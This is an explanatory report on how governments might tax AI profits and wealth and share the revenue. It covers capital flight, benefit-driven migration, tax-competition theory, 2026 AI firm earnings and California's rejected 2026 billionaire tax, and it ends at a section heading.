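# Sharing AI wealth when people and capital can move: capital flight, welfare migration and the transfer schemes that could last

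## Who can tax AI income and who can claim a share of it

Artificial intelligence earns very large profits for a small number of companies, and some officials and economists want governments to tax those profits and share the money with the public. One way to share it is an AI dividend, a regular payment to individuals that a government funds from AI income or from its own stake in AI firms. A government designing any such scheme has to account for people and capital moving across borders. If a state taxes AI income more heavily than its neighbours do, owners, profits or investment may move to those neighbours, which economists call capital flight. If it pays a generous benefit, people may move there or stay there to receive it, which is called welfare migration.

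In May 2026 the South Korean president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, proposed paying citizens a dividend out of taxes on AI profits. The Next Web's *South Korea plans a ‘future response fund’* (2026) gave a projection that profits at Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two Korean companies that make memory chips for AI data centres, would rise from 90 trillion won to more than 600 trillion won within the year. The main Korean share index fell by as much as 5.1% on the day of Kim's proposal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), and recovered part of the loss after he explained that he meant the "excess tax revenue" from the boom. The presidential office then called the idea his personal view, as AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reported. Investors were plainly paying attention, but the fall in share prices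 wasn't capital flight, because no factory moved.

### A state that pays every resident

Imagine a state with 10 million residents whose AI companies and their owners make $200 billion a year in profit. That profit is the tax base, meaning the amount to which the tax rate applies. The state taxes it at 25%, collects $50 billion, and divides the money equally:

dividend per person = (tax rate × tax base) ÷ number of people who can claim

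Each resident gets $5,000 a year.

The budget can fail through the tax base. If a fifth of the profit leaves, revenue drops to $40 billion and the dividend to $4,000. It can also fail through the number of claimants: if the profit stays but a million people move in, the same $50 billion pays each person about $4,545. When both happen together, the dividend comes to about $3,636. (The sums leave out what newcomers pay in other taxes and what they cost in schools and hospitals.)

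If the government has promised a $5,000 dividend, it needs $55 billion from a base of $160 billion, so it has to raise the rate from 25% to more than 34%. That gives the remaining owners a stronger reason to leave, and if they do, the rate has to rise again. A government that holds the rate and lets the dividend fall avoids this spiral, and the smaller payment attracts fewer people. Much of the danger therefore comes from promising a fixed sum, since a dividend that varies with revenue can't bankrupt the state, although it can become too small to make much difference.

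### One firm in four countries

Real AI companies spread their operations across countries, unlike the industry in the imagined state, which was entirely inside its borders. It therefore matters a lot which government has the right to tax what.

A hypothetical AI firm has its owner in one country, its servers in a second, a subsidiary that holds its patents in a third, and all its customers in a fourth. In one year, the subsidiary that runs the servers sells $100 million of subscriptions and spends $40 million on running costs, leaving a profit of $60 million before royalties. It then pays the patent subsidiary a $50 million royalty to use the technology and keeps $10 million.

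Tax lawyers and economists distinguish three principles for deciding who can tax in such a case. A residence-based tax applies where the owner lives, a source-based tax where the firm produces the income, and a destination-based tax where the customer is.

| Country | Principle | What its government can tax | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | Residence | Dividends to the owner, and gains when the owner sells shares | Whatever the firm pays out, or the owner gains on a sale |
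| The servers' | Source | Profit left in the operating subsidiary | $10 million |
| The patents' | Source | Royalty income | $50 million |
| The customers' | Destination | Sales to people in the country | $100 million of sales |

In *Fundamental Reform Options*, Devereux, Auerbach and colleagues (2021) add the country where the parent company has its headquarters as another candidate. They point out that profit needs investors, management, productive activity and buyers, so every country where one of these is located has some legal and political claim to it. Governments currently tax companies mainly at source.

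If the server country taxes profit at 25% and the patent country at 5%, the firm pays $2.5 million in each, or $5 million altogether. It would have paid $15 million if the whole $60 million had stayed in the server country. The firm saves $10 million because the server country lets it deduct the royalty as a cost.

The country where an owner lives can typically tax their capital income from anywhere in the world. But it usually has to wait until the firm pays a dividend or the owner sells, and until then, profit kept in the company can build up untaxed at the owner's level. When the owner's country and the country where the income arises both claim the right to tax it, the owner's country commonly credits the tax paid abroad or exempts the foreign income.

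The customers' country has no claim on the profit unless the firm opens an office or shop there, which would make it a source country too. It can still charge a sales tax or value-added tax on the subscriptions. At 20%, that would raise $20 million, although customers may pay some or all of it through higher prices. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that governments lose their taxing rights "entirely" when AI profits accrue to companies with headquarters abroad. That is about right for the profit of a firm that only sells into a country, but it is too strong as a general claim. The customers' country can still tax the sales, and a country that hosts the servers keeps its claim as a source country wherever the headquarters are.

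Economists have not settled which principle is best. Devereux's *Economic Theory of the Optimal Taxation of Multinational Profit* describes an older school that prefers residence taxation, because investors who owe the same tax wherever they invest have no tax reason to build in one country over another. It also describes a newer school that prefers source taxation because it does not distort who owns the capital.

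### Three kinds of capital flight

People use "capital flight" for at least three different events, and each does its damage to a different tax.

If the owner of the example firm emigrates to a country that does not tax dividends, the former home country loses its residence-based tax, even though the firm's servers, patents and customers have not moved.

Companies can also shift profits on paper, through royalties or internal loans. Michel's *Cato Tax Bootcamp* describes how a group borrows in a high-tax country, where it can often deduct the interest, and lends from a low-tax one, where its interest income is taxed less. The source country loses revenue even though the same people still do the same work there.

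New investment can also go elsewhere. A company keeps its existing data centre running but builds the next one abroad. This is probably the hardest form of capital flight to observe, because nothing leaves and the tax base only grows more slowly than it would have.

These movements can substitute for one another. A company that can book its profit in a low-tax country has less reason to move its operations there, as Devereux and colleagues explain, so a government that stops companies from shifting profit on paper may encourage them to move their operations instead. They give an example from the international reforms of the 2010s. Before the reforms, companies could move a patent to a low-tax subsidiary with hardly any staff. Under the newer rules, the subsidiary earns the royalty only if it has people who control the patent, which gives companies a reason to move those people too.

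A tax on sales to customers is much less exposed to all three, because few people will emigrate to save tax on a subscription.

### Rent and normal return

Whether a tax drives investment away also depends on which part of the profit it takes. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) defines the normal return as the risk-adjusted return an investor requires before making a particular investment. Anything above that is economic rent, so AI rent is profit from AI above the normal return.

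Suppose an investor will put $1 billion into a data centre only if it earns at least $80 million a year, and it actually earns $200 million. The first $80 million is the normal return and the other $120 million is rent. A 70% tax on the whole profit leaves $60 million, so the investor doesn't build. A 70% tax on the rent alone takes $84 million and leaves $116 million, so the investor still builds. This is why Korinek and Lockwood say that a tax on rent has no efficiency cost.

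That result needs a qualification when the investor can choose between countries. If the same data centre would earn the same $200 million across the border, where the tax on rent is only 20%, the investor would keep $176 million there against $116 million here, and so would move. Devereux and colleagues therefore single out location-specific rent, the part of the profit that a business could not earn anywhere else. A government could in principle tax all of it without losing the activity. Korinek and Lockwood's candidates for taxable rent in an AI economy vary widely in how closely they are tied to a location. Land and rare-earth deposits cannot move. A unique dataset can also earn a rent, but an engineer can copy it to a server abroad. The profit from a dominant position in the AI market need not depend on where the servers are either.

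Rent is also hard to measure. If ten companies take the same gamble and one succeeds, the winner's enormous profit may be only just enough to have made the gamble worthwhile for all ten. One textbook solution is a cash-flow tax. The company deducts the full cost of an investment in the year it spends the money and gets no deduction for interest, so the state in effect pays a share of the cost and receives the same share of the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood note that this works only if the state gives relief for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, which is difficult in practice.

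### Who can claim

On the spending side, a government has to decide who gets the money. If the imagined state paid its $50 billion to anyone who asked, about 8 billion people would qualify and each would receive roughly $6 a year. Tests of age or income aren't enough to limit the claimants, because they don't settle which country's children or poor are to be paid. The state also has to use citizenship, residence, work or waiting time, and it can combine them.

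With a citizenship rule, newcomers add nothing to the cost until they naturalise. But foreigners who have lived and paid tax in the country for years may get nothing, and the state has to decide whether to pay citizens who live abroad. A residence rule covers everyone who lives in the country, including newcomers as soon as they move in, so it encourages welfare migration the most.

Under a work rule, people qualify for payments if they have, or have had, a job. This limits migration to people who can find employment, which is a serious restriction today but would be a strange one if AI took over most paid work. Korinek and Lockwood discuss an earlier result by Korinek and Juelfs that when the economic value of labour collapses, tying transfers to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when they choose for themselves, such as social ties or political stability. Otherwise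 people are better off if they can choose freely whether to work and receive the same payment either way.

A waiting period requires new arrivals to live or work in the country for a set time before they can claim a share. With a five-year wait and a $5,000 annual dividend, a newcomer receives $25,000 less over those years than someone who already qualifies. That should discourage people who would come mainly for the money, but everyone who stays will eventually qualify.

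A government can avoid deciding which individuals qualify for a share by not paying individuals. In July 2026 South Korea announced that it would put extra tax revenue from the chip boom into a fund for industrial projects and support for younger generations (Connor, 2026, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*). The part of the fund that is invested in industry requires no decision about who qualifies.

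### Where the firms, profits and chips are in 2026

The United States has the strongest claims under both the residence and the source principle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China. Ownership is similarly concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, including any chips they own abroad. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude.

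The profits are distributed differently across countries, because chip suppliers currently make far more money than at least one leading model developer.

- NVIDIA, the American chip designer, reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.
- Samsung made a record $80.5 billion in a quarter, according to Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026).
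- SK hynix had an operating profit of $62.8 billion, which was 80% of its revenue, as Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reported.
- Alphabet, Google's parent, had operating income of $40.58 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributed $11.12 billion of that to the cloud business, which sells AI computing.
- Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

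A tax on Anthropic's operating profit would have raised nothing that quarter. The company blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it would have made a profit. Still, much of what customers pay AI developers evidently goes on to data centre owners and chip makers. South Korea therefore has a large source-based claim even though it has few of the leading AI developers. Taiwan has a similar claim because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026).

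The customers are more scattered. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). The figure measures usage rather than revenue and leaves out business customers, but it suggests that destination-based taxes would spread tax revenue over many more countries than source-based taxes do.

Future investment is even larger than current profit. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A data centre is easier to move to another country before construction starts than after it is built.

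All of this can be measured now, as can the growth in the fortunes of California's billionaires. The larger claim, that AI will move a big share of national income from workers to a few owners, is still a scenario. Korinek and Lockwood treat it as a possibility that many experts predict and others dispute, and they put capital's total share of today's output at only about a third. Ieong and colleagues simulated six scenarios for an average rich country. Ten-year tax revenue stayed roughly flat in the mildest and fell by up to 15% in the harshest, or by up to 28% after counting the cost of supporting displaced workers. They say these are not predictions. The profits above also don't directly show the size of AI rent, because company accounts do not separate rent from the normal return.

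## What economic theory predicts when taxpayers and recipients can both move

Long before the question of AI wealth arose, economists worried that taxpayers would leave and claimants would arrive, mostly in the context of cities and American states. Fiscal federalism, the study of which level of government should tax, spend and redistribute, grew out of this problem. Its traditional advice is to redistribute at the highest level available. Later models show when that advice holds, and a few imply the opposite.

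### Why redistribution went to the top

The American economist George Stigler argued in 1957 that if a town taxes high incomes steeply, its high earners tend to move out, and if it spends the money on its poorer residents, poor people from elsewhere tend to move in. He concluded that "redistribution is intrinsically a national policy" (quoted in Wildasin 2021, *Open Economy Public Finance*). In 1959 Richard Musgrave reached much the same view, that local governments should concentrate on providing services and leave redistribution and the management of booms and slumps to the national government.

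Wallace Oates built these ideas into a general theory in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism* and extended the worry to business. *Tax Competition and Migration* (Razin and Sadka, 2011) quotes his warning that officials who want to attract investment may keep taxes low by holding back spending that would have been worth its cost.

Wildasin also gives the example of seventeenth-century England, where each locality supported its own poor and the more generous ones attracted people from the rest. Parliament responded by restricting migration, and over the following centuries higher levels of government took over much of the cost. Governments can still either limit who can move in and claim benefits, or tax and pay benefits at a level of government that people can't easily leave.

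For AI income, though, even the national level may not be high enough. A national government can stop its own regions from undercutting each other, but owners, profits and investment can also cross national borders, and no world government exists to stop countries from undercutting each other. The United States is a partial exception. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, point out that its citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, and that those who renounce citizenship owe an exit tax on gains from assets they haven't yet sold. These rules deal with owners who emigrate, but they don't stop a company from booking its profits in Ireland or building its next data centre in the Gulf.

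### The case for letting governments compete

Charles Tiebout's 1956 paper presented mobility more favorably. In his account, people who are willing to pay for good schools gather in one town, while people who prefer low taxes gather in another. Their moves reveal what they want from government, which they otherwise have little reason to state honestly. This works if people can choose among many towns, know what each one offers, and don't need to live near a job, a condition Tiebout met by assuming that everyone lived on dividends.

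A local tax then works much like a price, and nobody pays more than the services are worth to them. The argument doesn't extend to redistribution, because the owner of an AI company who pays millions in tax and gets a $5,000 dividend back can do better in a town with no dividend. Musgrave also saw a difficulty on the recipients' side, since poor people gain from living among the rich just as rich people do. Boadway and Tremblay (2010), in *Reassessment of the Tiebout Model*, go further and find the model unconvincing both as a description of real federations and as a guide to designing one.

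Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan were more suspicious of government. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), they assumed that unrestrained governments will take as much revenue as they can. On that assumption, the ability to leave protects taxpayers, and an agreement among governments not to undercut each other's tax rates resembles a price-fixing cartel.

Much of the disagreement with Oates is about what a government does with an extra dollar. If officials would waste it, residents lose little when competition stops the government from collecting it. This objection applies less to an AI dividend that pays out all its revenue by formula than to general spending, because the dividend leaves officials nothing to waste. Brennan and Buchanan could reply that a government with the power to collect $50 billion can change the formula later.

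### How competition pushes tax rates down

In 1986 George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, and separately John Wilson, turned Oates's warning into formal models. The basic version has many small, identical states and a fixed total amount of capital. Capital moves freely between states, but people don't move. Each state taxes the capital within its borders to pay for a public service, and sets the rate that is best for its own residents.

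Suppose one of these states has $1 trillion of capital and taxes its value at 2% a year, which raises $20 billion. The government considers raising the rate to 2.1%.

1. Investors can earn the same return after tax in any other state, so they won't accept less here. Capital leaves until what remains earns enough before tax to cover the higher rate. Say that 2% of it goes, or $20 billion.
2. The state now collects 2.1% of $980 billion, which is $20.58 billion. It has gained $0.58 billion.
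3. Its residents have lost about $1 billion. The capital that stayed has to earn 0.1 percentage points more before tax, and that money comes out of wages and land rents, because workers with less equipment produce less.
4. The $20 billion of capital that left pays 2% tax in other states, which gain $0.4 billion between them.

Each extra dollar of revenue from the tax increase cost residents of the state that made it about $1.70, but it cost all the states together almost exactly $1. Each government therefore spends less than its residents would choose if capital did not move. If all the governments raised the rate together, capital could not avoid the increase by moving, and they would all be better off.

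The result is even worse if the government pays out the revenue as cash, because a dollar of cash is worth only a dollar to residents, while a dollar spent on a public service might be worth $1.70. Residents would lose $1 billion in wages and rents to receive $0.58 billion in transfers, so they would vote against the scheme even though it was meant to help them. Wildasin's review concludes that competition among small states eliminates this kind of tax and transfer altogether.

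The model's predictions depend heavily on its assumptions. Capital earns only a normal return, so there is no location-specific rent to tax. States also can't tax anything immobile. Wildasin notes that a state that can tax land, for instance, will drop its tax on capital and fund its services properly. Finally, the states are too small to affect what investors earn elsewhere. A modest capital tax in a large state lowers investors' returns everywhere, so the state's residents can gain from it. The United States, with most of the world's AI computing capacity, is large in this sense.

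Financial capital has at times behaved much as the model predicts. In autumn 1987 the West German government announced a 10% withholding tax on interest income. According to *The New Systems Competition* (Sinn, 2002), the country imported 3 billion Deutschmarks of long-term capital in the year before the announcement and exported 95 billion in the year after. The government repealed the tax four months after it took effect. This episode is a poor guide to how fast AI investment would respond, because a chip factory takes years to move, while a saver can move a bond portfolio in an afternoon.

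### Small states and clusters

The states in the basic model are identical, so none has more reason than another to undercut. When states differ in size, the smaller one has more reason to do so. Suppose a small state has a tax base of $10 billion, its large neighbour has $100 billion, and both charge 20%. If the small state cuts its rate to 15% and attracts $20 billion from its neighbour, its revenue rises from $2 billion to $4.5 billion. If the large state makes the same cut instead and attracts half of the small state's base, its revenue falls from $20 billion to $15.75 billion, because it loses five percentage points on its original $100 billion.

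In *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, Kanbur and Keen (1993) modeled two countries that tax goods and whose consumers can shop across the border. They found that tax competition harms both countries more when they differ in size. Agreeing on a single rate between the two existing rates hurts the small country, which can no longer undercut the large one, but agreeing only on a minimum rate in that range benefits both. The large country can still charge more than the minimum, so the small one keeps some of its advantage. This is an early theoretical argument for a tax floor, a minimum rate below which countries gain nothing by undercutting.

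The finding about a single rate is the less robust of the two. Yasar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, allowed producer prices to differ between the countries and found that the small one can then gain from a common rate. Both models are about shoppers. Their logic applies fairly well to profits that companies shift on paper, where a small country can also attract a tax base many times the size of its economy. It applies less well to factories and data centres, which need land, power and workers that a small country may not have.

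In 2004, Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman offered an explanation for why some high-tax places keep their industries. Firms in an industrial cluster earn more because their suppliers, specialist workers and customers are nearby. If a firm makes $200 million in the cluster and would make $150 million in a country with no tax, the cluster's government can tax it almost $50 million, or 25%, before it would gain by leaving. In their model, the country with the cluster sets its tax first, at the highest rate that would not make it worthwhile for the other country to lure the industry away. As trade gets easier, the advantage of being in the cluster first grows and then shrinks, so closer economic integration can raise taxes for a while.

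*Competition for Firms in an Oligopolistic Industry* reaches a related result without a cluster. In its model, two countries of different sizes compete for mobile firms, which earn some location rent even when they are spread across both countries. As trade costs fall, taxes drop until they become subsidies, and then rise again.

AI developers around San Francisco and chip makers in Taiwan look like good candidates for this sort of tax. But each firm's extra $50 million disappears if enough of the others leave, and a government could keep believing that its cluster was safe to tax until the departures were well under way.

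### When the recipients move too

In 1991 Wildasin analysed what happens when the recipients of a transfer can move. Suppose low-paid workers earn $20,000 everywhere, and one small state starts paying them a $5,000 benefit. Workers arrive from other states and compete for jobs until the local wage falls to about $15,000. Their total income is then about $20,000, the same as elsewhere, so the movement stops. The poor people who already lived there have gained almost nothing, while taxpayers support a larger group and employers pay less for labour.

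The other states benefit slightly because they have fewer low-paid workers, which raises wages there. Each state ignores this benefit to its neighbours when it sets policy, so they all redistribute less than they would jointly choose. A central government can correct this by paying part of the cost of each state's transfers. The model assumes that people can move freely and at no cost, that newcomers qualify at once, and that local wages fall as they arrive. With realistic moving costs, the intended recipients' gain from the transfers shrinks more slowly, and they keep more of it.

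Hans-Werner Sinn, a German economist, expects failures like this. His selection principle, set out in *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition* (1997), is that governments mostly do the things that markets do badly. Competition between governments, he argues, therefore brings the market failure back.

His main example treats the welfare state as insurance against an unlucky life. Parents might want such insurance for their children before they know how the children will turn out. No private company can sell it, because by the time the children are old enough to sign a contract, the successful ones know they would be paying for the others and refuse. The state solves this by making everybody join, but open borders let the successful leave the scheme by emigrating. Each government then has a reason to treat the people who pay in slightly better than its neighbours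 do, and the people who draw benefits slightly worse. Once every government has done this, nobody has a reason to move, and every country has less insurance than before.

Sinn expected this to dismantle the European welfare state over several decades. He cited New York City, where welfare rose from 12.5% to 23% of the budget during Mayor John Lindsay's first term in the late 1960s, and which nearly went bankrupt in 1975. This is weak evidence because New York had many other financial problems. His proposed remedy has held up better. He preferred delaying migrants' access to benefits over setting a common level of benefits, because countries with very different average incomes would struggle to agree on one.

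Muñoz (2023), in *How Much Are the Poor Losing From Tax Competition?*, quantified the case in which both taxpayers and recipients can move. Her model has two identical countries. Each taxes its residents' earnings at a single rate and divides the revenue equally among them. People who earn more than the average pay more than they get back, so a higher tax makes them more likely to leave, while it attracts people who earn less than the average. She compared countries that set their rates separately with countries that share one rate.

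Using French earnings data, she found that competition lowers the welfare of the poorer half of the population by 10 to 20% on average. She assumed only modest mobility: a 1% change in the share of income people keep after tax changes the number of residents at that income level by 0.1 to 0.4%. The evidence for these mobility figures comes mainly from high earners, and she says studies of how poorer people respond to transfers are very scarce. When she assumed that only top earners move, the welfare loss for the poorest was smaller, at 6.7% in a middle scenario.

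Nobody moves in her model. The countries are identical, so they all set the same low tax, and the whole loss comes from what each government thinks would happen if it raised its rate. Mobility can therefore affect a government's policy even when migration figures are low.

Razin and Sadka found the opposite for tax rates. In their model, taxes on labour and capital are higher when countries compete than when they coordinate. The model has a group of identical rich countries that compete for capital and receive skilled and unskilled migrants from the rest of the world. Migrants own no capital, pay tax on their wages and get the full uniform benefit as soon as they arrive. The native majority in each country votes on the policy.

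The reason is that a small country in the group takes the standard of living it must offer migrants as given. It ignores that becoming more generous raises what all the others have to offer and brings more migrants into the group as a whole. Countries that coordinate take this into account, so they cut taxes and benefits and admit fewer migrants. Razin and Sadka note that this leaves the migrants worse off.

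The two results differ largely because of where the recipients come from. In Muñoz's model they move between member countries, so when one government gains claimants, another saves money. In Razin and Sadka's they come from outside, so a generous policy can increase the total number of recipients. Under an agreement on AI taxes, governments that stop competing for capital will not necessarily raise their transfers if they are also trying to limit immigration from countries outside the agreement. Razin and Sadka (2013), in *Migration and Fiscal Competition within a Union*, add that when capital can move freely inside a union of richer and poorer countries, its members compete harder for migrants from outside.

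*Redistribution, Fiscal Competition, and the Politics of Economic Integration* considers two countries that pay for benefits with a source-based tax on capital. Redistribution suffers if only capital or only labour can move, but it may suffer less if both can. One plausible reason is that newcomers who take jobs make local capital more productive, which gives investors a reason to stay. This effect wouldn't help an AI dividend much if its claimants had no work to do.

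### The tax rate that raises the most money

A government planning a dividend needs to know how much revenue it can raise from a mobile tax base. That depends largely on the mobility semi-elasticity, *e*, which is the percentage of the base lost to moves when the tax rate rises by one percentage point. If *e* is 10, a one-point increase drives away about 10% of the base.

Call the tax rate *t* and the base *Z*, so that revenue is *t* × *Z*. A small increase in the rate has two effects. The government collects more on everything that stays, a gain of *Z* times the increase. It also loses a base of *e* × *Z* times the increase, on which it had been collecting *t*. Putting the two together:

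change in revenue = *Z* × (1 − *e* × *t*) × (increase in rate)

As long as *e* × *t* is less than 1, a higher rate brings in more money. Above that point it brings in less. Revenue therefore peaks where

*t* = 1/*e*

Boll and colleagues use *e* = 10 for a wealth tax, in line with studies of Spain and Switzerland. At that value, revenue would peak at a tax rate of 10% a year, compared with 2% if *e* were 50.

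A sensible tax rate is below the peak. The same bracket, 1 − *e* × *t*, appears in the basic tax competition model, where raising another dollar of revenue costs residents 1/(1 − *e* × *t*) dollars, which becomes infinite at the peak. Revenue also changes fairly little near the peak. When *e* is 10, a 5% tax raises more than four-fifths as much as the peak rate of 10%. If the people who leave were also paying other taxes, total revenue peaks at a lower rate.

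Governments can change *e*. It is large when a neighbouring state with no tax is an hour's drive away, and smaller when the neighbours have the same tax or when people still owe it after they leave. Leaving a country is harder than leaving a city, so a national tax can have a higher peak than a local one, which is the old argument for redistributing at a higher level of government.

### A budget with two leaks

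Once the number of claimants can change as well, a scheme breaks even when

tax rate × remaining base = benefit per person × number of claimants

Suppose the imagined state with 10 million residents and $200 billion of annual AI profit taxes AI wealth instead of that profit. Investors value its AI companies at ten times their annual profit, or $2 trillion. The government promises everyone $5,000 a year, which costs $50 billion if nobody moves.

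Now suppose the base shrinks as the tax rises, with *e* = 10. A tax at rate *t* leaves a base of $2 trillion × exp(−10*t*), so each extra percentage point removes just under a tenth of the remaining base. Suppose also that the number of claimants grows at a continuously compounded rate of 2% for every $1,000 of benefit, to 10 million × exp(0.02 × *b*), where *b* is the benefit in thousands of dollars. A $5,000 benefit then brings the number of claimants to about 11 million and the cost to about $55 billion. The newcomers own no AI wealth, so they add nothing to the base.

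| Who moves | Remaining base | Claimants | Annual cost | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.00 trillion | 10 million | $50 billion | 2.5% |
| Recipients only | $2.00 trillion | 11 million | $55 billion | 2.8% |
| Owners only | $1.40 trillion | 10 million | $50 billion | 3.6% |
| Both | $1.31 trillion | 11 million | $55 billion | 4.2% |

In-migration alone adds about 0.3 percentage points to the rate, and flight alone adds about 1.1. Together they add 1.7, because the extra claimants push the rate up and the higher rate drives out more of the base. A rule barring newcomers from claiming would move the state from the bottom row to the one above it. Part of the saving would come from owners who stayed because the rate was lower.

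The example covers only movement, but a permanent wealth tax also shrinks fortunes every year. Boll and colleagues estimate that California's billionaires, weighted by wealth, have been on the Forbes list for about 15 years on average. If they had paid the tax throughout that time, their fortunes would be considerably smaller today. Including this effect lowers the long-run revenue-maximising rate from 10% to 3.8%, which is less than the 4.2% the imagined state needs. The state could probably keep its promise at first, but not decades later unless AI wealth had grown a great deal.

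### A fixed promise and a variable dividend

The state can still fund its promise in all four rows of the table, but it could not if recipients were much more mobile. If the continuously compounded rate were 20% instead of 2%, the number of claimants would be 10 million × exp(0.2 × *b*). A $5,000 benefit would eventually attract 17 million newcomers, and the cost would reach about $136 billion a year. The tax can raise at most about $74 billion, at a rate of 10%, so no tax rate could pay for the promise, and raising the rate above 10% would widen the gap.

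The government might not notice this at first, because people take time to move. In its first year the scheme would cost close to $50 billion and look affordable. The 20% figure is only meant to show that there is a point past which the government couldn't keep its promise. Denmark's benefit cuts for newcomers provide some of the better evidence on how many people actually move for benefits.

A dividend that pays out whatever the tax collects has no such breaking point. If the state holds its rate at 2.5%, some owners leave and the state collects about $39 billion. With the same very mobile recipients, 16 million people share that money and the dividend settles at roughly $2,400 each. With the milder response of 2% per $1,000, it settles at about $3,600.

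The original residents may be unhappy with this result. They expected $5,000, and the same revenue would pay them about $3,900 each if no one else could claim. Raising the tax doesn't help them much. At 10%, four times the original rate, the dividend rises only to about $3,600 when recipients are very mobile, and the state loses nearly two-thirds of its tax base. A variable dividend keeps the budget balanced, but it needs an eligibility rule to keep the payment from shrinking.

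In this example, the tax rate that raises the most revenue also funds the largest dividend, because newcomers respond only to the dividend. Muñoz shows that the rate that maximizes revenue and the rate that maximizes the dividend can differ when the tax directly changes how many people live in the country and share the money.

Whether a payment is fixed or variable also affects how neighbouring governments behave. Hindriks's *Tax versus Transfer Competition* compares the two in a model where rich and poor can both move, though not freely. In the model, governments redistribute much less when they compete by setting transfers and letting taxes adjust than when they compete by setting taxes and letting transfers adjust.

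For example, if one of two neighbouring states raises its tax and its benefit, some of its rich residents move next door and some of the neighbour's poor residents move in. The neighbour then has more revenue and fewer claimants. If it has fixed its tax rate, its benefit rises, so fewer of its poor residents leave. If it has fixed its benefit instead, it can cut its tax, which attracts still more of the first state's rich residents.

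## California's billionaire tax: AI fortunes inside a federation

In November 2026 California voters rejected a tax much like the imagined state's tax on AI wealth. Proposition 40, the 2026 Billionaire Tax Act, would have taken 5% of the net worth of the state's billionaires, whose combined fortunes had more than doubled in three years, largely because of AI. Because the tax never took effect, nobody knows what it would have raised. But some of the richest people in the world reportedly left California before the vote, and two teams of economists made detailed estimates of what the state stood to gain or lose.

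A single American state is about the hardest place to tax owners based on where they live. A Californian who moves to Texas, Florida or Nevada needs no visa, pays no state income tax there, and can keep the same companies and sell to the same customers.

### What the measure would have taxed

SEIU-UHW, a union of health care workers, sponsored the measure to replace federal health care money that Congress had cut in July 2025. The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and were worth more than $1 billion at the end of that year, counting assets worldwide. It excluded directly owned real estate and most pensions. Taxpayers could spread the payments over five years for a small extra charge.

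The 5% rate would have applied to the whole fortune, including the first $1 billion. To avoid a sudden jump at the threshold, the rate would have risen in a straight line from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, as Galle, Gamage and colleagues explain in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*. Someone with $1.02 billion would have owed 1%, or $10.2 million, and someone with $1.1 billion would have owed 5%, or $55 million.

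Listed shares are easy to value, and they made up about two-thirds of the billionaires' wealth. For private companies, the default formula was book value plus 7.5 times average annual profit. That formula would greatly undervalue an AI developer that loses money, so the measure also set a floor at the price investors had recently paid for shares. Boll and colleagues note how fast this floor could rise. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so a founder with the same shares would have owed about two and a half times as much at the later valuation. Owners with few liquid assets could postpone payment until they sold shares or took money out of the company.

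The measure would have paid for services rather than a dividend. Health care would have received 90% of the money, with most of the rest going to education and food aid. Much of the spending would have restored existing programmes, so it probably wouldn't have given people elsewhere much new reason to move to California. Divided equally among roughly 39 million Californians, $100 billion would have been a single payment of about $2,500 each.

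### Why the income tax misses these fortunes

Boll and colleagues used *Forbes* magazine's list to count 175 California billionaires with a combined $843 billion at the end of 2022, and 240 with $2,055 billion at the end of 2025. Technology accounts for 73% of this wealth. Four people held 43% of it: Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Their combined wealth more than quadrupled over those three years.

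Most of the growth came from share prices, which rose because investors expect AI to bring much larger profits later. A wealth tax would therefore collect money now on profits that the companies may not earn for years, if they earn them at all. Revenue would also depend heavily on the valuation date. In the first half of 2026, the billionaires' total wealth ranged from $1.93 trillion to $2.35 trillion, enough to change revenue by about $20 billion.

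California's top income tax rate is 13.3%, yet its billionaires paid only about 0.2% of their wealth in state income tax each year from 2023 to 2025, or $3.2 billion a year. They paid so little because, as described earlier, the state usually can't tax a gain until the owner sells. If a founder keeps shares that rise from $10 to $500, the $490 gain is unrealised and no tax is due. Boll and colleagues estimate that unrealised gains make up at least 80% of the billionaires' wealth.

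For example, the wealth of the four richest billionaires grew by $723 billion between 2019 and 2025, but they realised only $11.8 billion in capital gains. Their companies paid out 3.7% of after-tax profits as dividends. The four also gave away $17.4 billion of shares, which let them deduct the gifts without paying tax on the gains. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet shares and received no dividends from the company, so they paid no California income tax on their Alphabet holdings, even though each man's share of its profits over those years was about $10 billion.

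The four pledged only $3.1 billion of shares in seven years, so the popular explanation that the very rich live on loans secured by their shares accounts for little here.

If 80% of a fortune is unrealised gain, a 5% tax on the whole fortune equals a 6.25% tax on the gain. Boll and colleagues point out that this is less than half the rate California charges on gains from a sale. The comparison makes the tax look slightly lighter than it is, since an owner who later sold the shares while living in California would still owe income tax on the same gain.

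### Why the residence date came so soon

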